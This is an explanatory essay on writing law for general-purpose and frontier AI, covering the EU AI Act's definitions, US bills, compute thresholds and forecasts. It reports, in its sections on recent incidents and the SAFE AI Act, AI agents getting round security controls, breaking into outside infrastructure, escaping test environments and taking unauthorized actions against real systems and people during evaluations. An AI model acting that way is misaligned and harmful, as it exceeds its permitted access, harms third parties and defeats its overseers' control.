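# Writing law for general-purpose AI before the most capable systems exist

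## What general-purpose AI is and which laws now cover it

General-purpose AI can do many unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or interpreting laboratory results, without a separate design for each. Narrow AI does a single job, such as reading number plates. General-purpose AI became a regulatory category with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of places that host no leading AI developer. California and New York have since passed laws on the largest models, and members of the United States Congress have proposed a series of bills. Much of this drafting concerns systems more capable than any yet built, so drafters have to describe systems that nobody has been able to examine and decide now what the makers will owe the public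 once those systems exist.

### Models, systems and developers

Statutes in this field attach duties to models, systems and developers, which are different things. A model is the core of an AI product. It consists of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how the software turns an input into an output. Training produces the weights. To train a language model, a computer predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments.

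A system is the product built around a model. It adds an interface, standing instructions, filters on what goes in and out, and often tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code. An agent is a system in which the model works in a loop. It picks a step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. The developer is the organisation that trains the model ("provider" in the EU Act). Another company often builds the system, so a tutoring app, a hospital's records tool and a programmer's assistant may all use the same model.

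This arrangement is the main reason for regulating models separately. Schwab and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. Their example is sexual imagery of children. The training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, while the images may appear anywhere the model is available. A law that covered only uses would deal with the tutoring app and the hospital tool one at a time, probably through different regulators, and would not cover the company able to fix the fault at its source. But tools add abilities that a model lacks on its own, and a law that covered only models may not cover the resulting risks. For example, an agent with access to a company's network can do damage that the same model in a chat window cannot.

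American bills usually use the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted by others to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more computation than a threshold set in the statute.

### Training computation and capability evaluations

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total for the usual kind of language model:

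training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training run. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four to calculate the corrections. A model with one trillion weights and 50 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the training run in about 87 days.

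FLOP in this sense is a total number of operations, while operations per second measure speed. Even specialists confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international AI rules up to June 2026, defines the legal unit as operations "per second". Taken literally, this would measure the size of the computer and leave out how long it ran. Training computation appeals to legislatures because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures what went into a model, and two models with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can do.

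A capability evaluation tests a model's abilities directly. Testers choose an ability of concern, such as breaking into a computer network, and set tasks with an outcome they can check, such as whether the model obtained a hidden file. They give the model tools and a number of attempts, then compare its success rate with that of human specialists or earlier models. Developers may run these tests themselves. Government bodies also run them, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has agreements to assess models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before their release.

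Success in such a test shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better instructions or more attempts might have led to success. The tests can also be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK institute and two developers published accounts of agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute alone had recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

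### What already exists in December 2026

"General-purpose" describes the breadth of an AI system's abilities, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) also imply a level of skill. AGI would match people across most cognitive tasks, and ASI would exceed them. Experts have not agreed on a definition of either term, and some bills define ASI broadly enough to include systems that only match people. Any AGI would be general-purpose AI, but a model that can attempt almost anything and does most of it badly is general-purpose without being AGI. Chess programs have outplayed every human for two decades, but they are narrow AI rather than superintelligence because their skill is limited to one field.

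Much of this range already exists. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. CSIS links that release to a change in attitude at the White House, which for the first time under the current administration briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release.

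Agents working in groups have also done damage. In the Hugging Face incident, named after the company whose systems they entered, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated, got round security controls and broke into outside infrastructure. The technology lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that the incident's scale and sophistication were shocking even by the standards of AI-safety research (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models during testing (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

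No developer has yet shown a system that exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, or one that can do all of AI research without them. The second would make recursive self-improvement possible, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. People who follow AI closely disagree about how far off that is, and some think it is very near. One commentator, Mowshowitz (2026), writes in *RTFB*, a close reading of two California bills, that recursive self-improvement could well be less than a year away, and for that reason supports a bill that would have seemed too risky to endorse a year earlier. Legislatures can now write rules in advance only for the most capable systems, because less capable ones already exist.

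### Laws in force and bills in progress

There is little binding law on general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring third-party evaluation. CSIS describes the Illinois bill as "approved", which does not make clear whether the governor had signed it.

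Elsewhere, governments have mostly issued guidance and strategy papers. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. None of the twenty outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Few models seem to fall under the strictest rules, even where laws apply. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws. It estimated that around fifteen more fell between that level and 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the EU's upper tier. These are outside estimates, and Mythos is not among the three, so the true number is probably higher.

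Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with non-consensual sexual images. The executive branch has partly filled the gap. In June, an order set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and an export-control directive barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another model, Fable. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A president can issue or withdraw such measures within weeks.

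| Instrument | Sponsor or body | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | Enacted June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | National Assembly | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Sen. Scott Wiener | Signed September 2025 | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | State legislature | Signed December 2025 | Enacted |
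| SB 315, Illinois | State legislature | By June 2026 | Approved |
| S.2938, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Introduced September 2025 | Bill, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte (original, H.R. 9925); Rep. Lori Trahan (revision) | July 2026; revision by early December 2026 | Bill, not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders | Unveiled 23 September 2026 | Proposal, not enacted |
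| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Text released 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Early December 2026 | Bill, not enacted |
| AB 1 (ASSURE Act), California | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | 7 December 2026 | Introduced |
| SB 27 (Keeping Human Control of AI Act), California | Sen. Josh Becker | 7 December 2026 | Introduced |

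The federal bills in the table have very little time left, because any that have not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. They are still the best guide to where federal drafting is heading, and it has moved quickly. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act of July would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

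Hashim and colleagues find the same basic design in the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release, while FRONTIER would impose no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and cover internal use of a model by the developer's own staff. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its text appeared on 2 December (Targeted News Service), less than two weeks after its sponsors published an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

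Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The draft Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, would override state and local laws on AI-model development for three years. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of what California now proposes.

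California's new bills grew partly out of a year's experience with SB 53. It remains unclear whether the law required any of that year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, to be reported to the government, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Much of what the public knows about those incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them. The page promotes Bauer-Kahan's own bill, but it makes a specific complaint about a law that seemed designed for such events. AB 1 would widen the reporting duty, add state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and lower the computation threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 27 would limit the computing resources that developers may devote to recursive self-improvement. The legislature will begin substantive work on both bills on 4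 January 2027.

### Four test systems

These provisions are easiest to compare using concrete cases. The four systems below are invented, and their figures fall on different sides of the thresholds legislatures have set.

| System | What it is | Training computation | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A speech transcriber | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Any company |
| B | A general model on sale to the public | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A large company with $8 billion revenue and $12 billion AI spending over three years |
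| C | A general model that nearly matches B on tests | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A start-up with $20 million revenue |
| D | A model stronger than B that runs as a team of agents doing AI research, never sold | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same company as B |

System A only turns recorded speech into text. Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, the threshold at which CSIS says the EU's basic duties begin, so it tests whether a definition covers narrow software because of the compute used to train it. System B is the case most drafters have in mind. Its developer's finances matter because statutes use them to assign duties. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and AB 1 reserves its heavier duties for those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

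System C used one-fiftieth of B's training computation. By the formula above, it might have 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Governor Gavin Newsom had this sort of model in mind in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted.

System D has no customers, so a law whose duties begin when a company sells or releases a model may never apply to it. Yet it is the most capable of the four and does the kind of work that could lead to recursive self-improvement. A system kept in-house can also have effects outside the company. For example, OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face when the break-in happened.

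## Deciding whether to legislate before the system exists

A legislature could wait until a company builds something like system D and its effects are clear, or it could write the rules beforehand and risk getting them wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

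### Collingridge's dilemma

People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

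Collingridge used the car as an example. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that manufacturers in 1908 could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see those effects, but altering the car means altering many other things that have come to depend on it. Something similar happens to a general-purpose model as companies build products on it, because a change to the model can then affect both a hospital's records tool and a tutoring app. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

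Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that someone would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it at little cost. He admitted that this flexibility is itself expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell whether it is worth the expense without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be, and that a person who knew nothing about the future might as well choose at random. But he thinks such complete ignorance is unusual. For example, forecasters in 1990 could say much more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the car.

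General-purpose AI in 2026 seems closer to the electric car. Legislators know that agents can break into outside networks, because it has happened. They know far less about a system that could do AI research without people. Collingridge's advice also applies to the statute, since legislators write it with poor information. It matters how soon anyone would notice an error in the law and how hard it would be for the legislature to correct it.

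### The case for acting early

A fairly complete argument for early federal law comes from Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on the draft Great American AI Act. It has four premises:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the government may have to intervene heavily.
3. Only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional position to do that work.
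4. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in days, or even months.

Bullock concludes that Congress should start building that expertise now.

The first premise is easier to accept than it looks because it requires only a realistic possibility. Someone who expects superintelligence in twenty years could accept it and disagree only about how much to spend on preparation. The second premise follows fairly easily from the first. A critic might dispute the third by pointing to California, New York and Illinois, which have passed laws while Congress has not acted. Bullock calls those laws an important foundation but doubts that a state can run a complex, technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

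The fourth premise has the best evidence. When the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive on 12 June 2026, Anthropic in practice had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, including Americans. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise. He objects that officials were apparently surprised by the problem and improvised with legal powers not designed for AI, without giving the company due process. A government without a suitable law can still act, but it may act clumsily.

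The conclusion is also limited to supporting a funded agency with expert staff, and it leaves open which safety standards Congress should write. The draft Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Bullock himself opposed passing the draft as it stood because he thought overriding state laws would do more harm than the federal provisions would do good. An early law can therefore be worse than none if it blocks other attempts to solve the same problem.

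The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act argue more from events than from forecasts. In the statement her office issued with the bill's outline, Rep. Sara Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Maloy adds that developers should show they have "done their homework" before wide use. Arguing from events largely avoids the charge of speculation, but incidents involving today's agents are good evidence for duties on today's developers and less direct evidence about what a much stronger system would do.

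### The case for waiting

The main objection to early law is that it gives up real benefits to prevent harms that may never happen. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes this objection in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, was responding to Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, so applying his argument to milder laws requires some care.

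Castro says that AI's benefits are "already tangible", while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative". But the tangible benefits come from existing models, which a ban on future advances could leave on the market. Such a ban would give up the medical breakthroughs and lower costs that more capable systems might bring, which are also predictions. They may well be good predictions, but a legislator who discounts forecasts of harm because they are forecasts should discount these as well.

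He also argues that a ban would give China a strategic advantage, since China would keep developing AI regardless. This is a strong objection to any rule that stops or slows development, but a weak one to a duty to report incidents. The people most afraid of superintelligence accept part of the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) says that a dangerous system built anywhere would threaten everyone. It concludes that the United States needs international agreements, and that domestic institutions would give it more credibility in negotiating them.

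Castro wants safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside development, and Congress to strengthen them. This is compatible with Bullock's case for a capable agency, but he and Bullock disagree over whether government should have power to stop or restrict a system before it has done harm.

A legislature might also wait for better evidence, but it may learn little unless it requires disclosure in the meantime. The companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them, and even SB 53 may not require them to report an event like the Hugging Face attack.

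There is also the danger that early rules will fix mistaken assumptions in law. The EU came close to doing this.

### How the EU's general-purpose rules came about

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by "intended purpose", defined as the use the provider intended according to its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software for screening job applications counted as high-risk because its provider sold it for that purpose. A general-purpose model can also screen job applications, but its provider doesn't sell it for any single purpose, so it did not clearly fit the scheme. The proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, although in 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many different tasks.

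The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, noticed the gap within months. In November 2021, a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency introduced the term "general purpose AI system", mainly to exempt such systems. Selling one would not in itself bring it under the Act. Whichever company put it to a high-risk use would bear the duties.

The Council had changed its mind by the time it adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. The new text applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk purposes. The Commission was to work out how in a further legal act, due within 18 months of the AI Act's entry into force. A provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

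OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before that vote and too late to shape the text. The European Parliament had more time, and its position of 14 June 2023 placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models, whatever anyone later used the models for. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks, keep technical documentation and register their models. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on the present two tiers of duties. The final regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The general-purpose duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began a year later, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

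Someone who favours waiting can fairly argue that the 2021 proposal was based on a view of AI that looked out of date in less than two years. If the EU had enacted it quickly, correcting the mistake would have required a new regulation, so the delay made the correction easier.

But the unfinished bill also saved time. The EU signed a law covering such models about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, while the Act as a whole took about 38 months from the Commission's proposal. A fresh proposal in 2023 would probably have taken longer than 18 months. The problem was also partly foreseeable. The Council had named the category a year before ChatGPT, but governments missed its importance. The episode is stronger evidence against building a whole statute on one description of the technology than against starting early.

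### Four forms of early provision

"Legislating early" can mean several things, and the objections above don't apply equally to all of them.

A legislature can impose duties that take effect now, as SB 53 does by requiring safety frameworks. Such duties start producing information immediately, and any faults in them show up while AI systems are still fairly manageable. Bullock reports that xAI has met SB 53's requirement with a bare-bones document that describes its practices in general terms, and that the law offers no realistic way to demand a better one. The result is disappointing, but it is the kind of mistake Collingridge preferred, because it came to light within months and did limited damage.

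A conditional provision takes effect only when a developer or model meets a stated condition. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used such provisions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. System B's developer would meet both sets of conditions at once, while System C's would have none of these duties until it trained a far larger model.

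The legislature can reserve a rule for systems stronger than any yet built by setting a condition that no current model meets. If no such system ever appears, the rule imposes almost no burden, which answers much of ITIF's objection. But the condition may measure the wrong thing, and nobody may discover that until a dangerous system has already fallen outside the rule, which makes the mistake hard to catch by Collingridge's standard.

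An enabling clause leaves the details of a law to a regulator. Bullock's comparison of two audit schemes shows why a legislature might want such a clause. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its law gives no agency explicit power to define these for frontier AI. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. The draft Great American AI Act would have let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licences and make rules on conflicts of interest. The EU Council took the same approach in 2022 when it told the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements later.

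An enabling clause is weak because it depends on the people who hold the power. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, and that his department might not prioritise the new rules. Bullock would still enact the powers, so that they exist if political attitudes change. He also warns that American courts have grown sceptical of agencies that interpret broad grants of power generously. The draft Act didn't clearly specify what would happen to a developer whose safety measures an auditor found inadequate, and Bullock would rather have Congress settle that in the statute than hope a regulator can.

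Finally, a legislature can order a study and decide later. The most developed American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Testers with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers would try to get past a model's safeguards. They would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or a model deceiving its operators.

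Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan, drawing on the test results, for permanent federal oversight. The plan would cover standards, certification, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware, and could propose a new agency. The Secretary would update it at least once a year until the programme expired after seven years. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would also develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

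MIRI welcomes the bill as a way to understand the technology now so that government can act later. The bill leaves the choice of a permanent system open, but it is more than a study because it would impose binding duties on developers. They would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a covered model without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

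MIRI's main criticism is that the bill requires no disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. The ban on release, for example, would never affect System D, because it covers only access outside the developer's custody. The duty to supply materials on request is broader, and D's developer would already be subject to it because of B. The Energy Secretary could arguably request D's weights too, but would first have to learn that D existed.

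### When the duties would begin

When a law's duties start can matter more than when it passes. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the sponsors reintroduced the bill in the next Congress and it became law in July 2027, which would be quick, most of its duties would not bind developers until January 2029.

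Whether that is soon enough depends on whose forecast one believes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. The group's mid-year update shortened its timelines slightly further.

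Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 went much further. All of its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much slower forecast, based on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey is old by the standards of this field, and the same survey a year earlier had given a date of 2060.

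| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Most SAFE duties, from January 2029, would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, before the early 2026 revision | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Most of a year before |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | About six months after |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | 2027 | At least a year after |
| Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | AI outperforms people at every task | 2047 | About 18 years before |

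The rows do not all use the same milestone, so differences between their dates are not necessarily disagreements. But in the first two rows, one revision by one forecaster was enough to make the same start date late instead of early. A drafter should probably not rely on any of these dates.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology works. If they are right, legislators have more time to write rules for AI in hospitals or schools. The argument applies less to system D, which can do its work before any other organisation adopts it.

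A study mandate with no interim duties could take even longer. If Congress enacted S.2938's timetable on 1 July 2027, the plan for permanent oversight would be due by 25 June 2028. If Congress then took a year to pass a law based on that plan, and the law had the same 18-month delay as SAFE, the permanent duties would start around the end of 2030.

Some delay is hard to avoid because officials would first have to write the safety standards that SAFE would require models to meet. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, but it mostly requires companies to write and publish their own documents. Incident reports and access for government evaluators need much less preparation than the standards, so Congress could start those duties within weeks and keep the 18 months for the standards. Otherwise, from July 2027 the Commerce Secretary could have the power to halt a dangerous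 model but little new information about when to use that power.

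## Defining a system that has no fixed task

Conditional duties, enabling clauses and study programmes all depend on a definition of the systems they cover. Product-safety law usually starts from the purpose the manufacturer states for a product. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, declares what the pump is for, engineers test it for that use, and a regulator checks the tests. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied this method to AI by relying on a system's "intended purpose", but general-purpose models did not fit because they have no fixed task.

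### Why intended purpose fails

The maker of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses because customers choose most of them after the sale. Declaring a narrow use does not reliably limit the model. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. With the right prompts, players could get the game to do other things that GPT-3 could do. The maker also may not know everything the model can do, since some abilities appear only with particular kinds of input. A safety assessment based on declared uses would miss both the undeclared uses and the undiscovered abilities.

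The Council's 2022 text defined a general-purpose system as one that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation, question answering, or image and speech recognition. This definition still relied on the provider's intention, and the functions were very ordinary. Uuk and colleagues warn that it might have covered linear regression, a basic statistical method that fits a straight line to data. It would probably also have covered System A, which only does speech recognition. In a survey they cite, 45 percent of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13 percent were not sure.

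### What a good legal definition requires

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2023) proposes criteria for definitions like these. A definition should not be over-inclusive (covering things that need no regulation) or under-inclusive (missing things that need it). It should be precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to survive technical change.

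Some of these tests have legal force. An over-inclusive EU law may breach the principle of proportionality, and a vague one may breach the principle of legal certainty. American courts can strike down a statute if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Schuett treats practicability and flexibility as good legislative practice.

In "Defining the Scope of AI Regulations", Jonas Schuett finds that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" are flexible but imprecise, and that they cover both too much and too little. For example, a definition that covers machines able to achieve their goals includes a harmless game-playing program but leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. He recommends that legislators drop the term and define the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that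 cause the risk. General-purpose AI has no fixed application, so legislators can define it only by technical approach or capability.

### Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act

The final EU Act uses both. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model in several parts.

| Part of the definition | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI model" | Covers the model; Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI system | When a retrained model becomes a new one |
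| "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | Describes the typical case; the word "including" comes before it, so a model trained in another way can qualify | How much data is "large" |
| "displays significant generality" | Excludes narrow models | How to measure generality |
| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Makes ability the test, whatever the maker intended | What counts as one task, how many are enough, and how well the model must do them |
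| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Covers downloads, paid online access and physical copies alike | Whether a company's own use counts as placing on the market |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Requires that products could use the model | Whether this includes a model that its developer never shares |
| Exception for research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market | Leaves out experimental models | When research ends and use begins |

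Self-supervision means learning by predicting parts of the data from other parts.

The most important change from the earlier drafts is that a model's abilities now matter more than its maker's intentions, so a developer cannot escape the definition by describing a capable model as a tutoring aid. The wording should also last, because it names no particular design. But Article 3(63) is too imprecise for a company whose model can summarise, translate and answer questions about documents to tell whether those are three distinct tasks or one, or whether three would be enough. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, offers some help by suggesting that a model be treated as general if it has at least a billion parameters (weights) and its developer trained it in the typical way.

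### Four ways to measure generality

In June 2023, while the Act was under negotiation, Uuk and colleagues examined four ways to decide whether a system performs enough "distinct tasks" to count as general-purpose.

The simplest approach is to count tasks. One proposal would have the EU publish an official list of tasks and treat a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably carry out ten or more of them without substantial modification. Someone would have to write and update that list, and existing lists differ in how finely they divide work. The American occupational database O*NET has about 19,500 task statements, which treat "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as different tasks, but it also has a list of only 300 broader work activities. The choice of list could therefore decide whether a system counts as general-purpose. A fixed number would also give developers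 a reason to keep their systems just below it.

Counting the tasks a system can do also doesn't show how well it does them. A crude autocomplete program can in theory write a complex report, but it would do so badly. Measuring performance solves this by requiring a system to do each task reasonably well. Regulators would then need a benchmark (a standard test) and a pass mark for every task, and they would have to ensure that the tests measured the abilities relevant to the law. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation might also misrepresent what its system could do.

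Adaptability is the ability to take on new tasks. Testers would give a system an unfamiliar task with few or no examples and see how well it did. A face-recognition program would fail because it can do very little with anything except faces. The test doesn't require a complete list of tasks, and it would have revealed the wider abilities of the system behind AI Dungeon. But some systems without a fixed purpose don't learn new tasks this way, so failing the test would not prove that a system was narrow.

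The last approach is to test for emergence, meaning abilities that appear as developers increase a model's size, data or computation. A model with 100 billion weights may do tasks that a model of the same design with one billion cannot. Emergence helps explain why nobody can write a fixed list of such models' tasks in advance. But it is a poor legal test because people cannot always predict which models will show it. Uuk and colleagues accept that its absence may not be enough to exclude a system.

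Article 3(63) combines the first two approaches, since "a wide range" refers to how many tasks a model can perform and "competently" refers to how well it performs them. It does not list the tasks or set a passing score.

### The Commission's numerical test

The Commission filled this gap two years later, shortly before the duties took effect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of tasks as unworkable and use a substitute that developers can check more easily. A model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

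- Its training used more than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

The first condition roughly matches the billion parameters in Recital 98. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model with a billion weights reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission set the second condition because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output does. Image and video generators are usually less versatile, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many different things.

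The Commission changed the test considerably during drafting. The final computation figure is ten times the one in the consultation draft, and the condition on types of output is new, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission said the lower figure came from smaller models built by universities and research non-profits, and that it did not consider these models representative of those the Act should cover. Even the higher figure covers many models. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much computation and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

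A model that meets both conditions still falls outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, and a model that is in fact general counts even if it doesn't meet them. The guidelines give examples of hypothetical models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A chess-playing model and a weather model don't meet the output condition. A speech transcription model and a song generator meet both conditions but are too narrow to count.

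System A is almost the same as the Commission's transcriber. Its 2 × 10²³ FLOP and text output make it presumptively general-purpose, and the exception then excludes it. Without the exception, the test would be over-inclusive by Schuett's standard, but the exception brings back the vague question of what counts as narrow. The answer is obvious for a transcriber and less so for a medical model that transcribes consultations, summarises them, drafts referral letters and suggests diagnoses.

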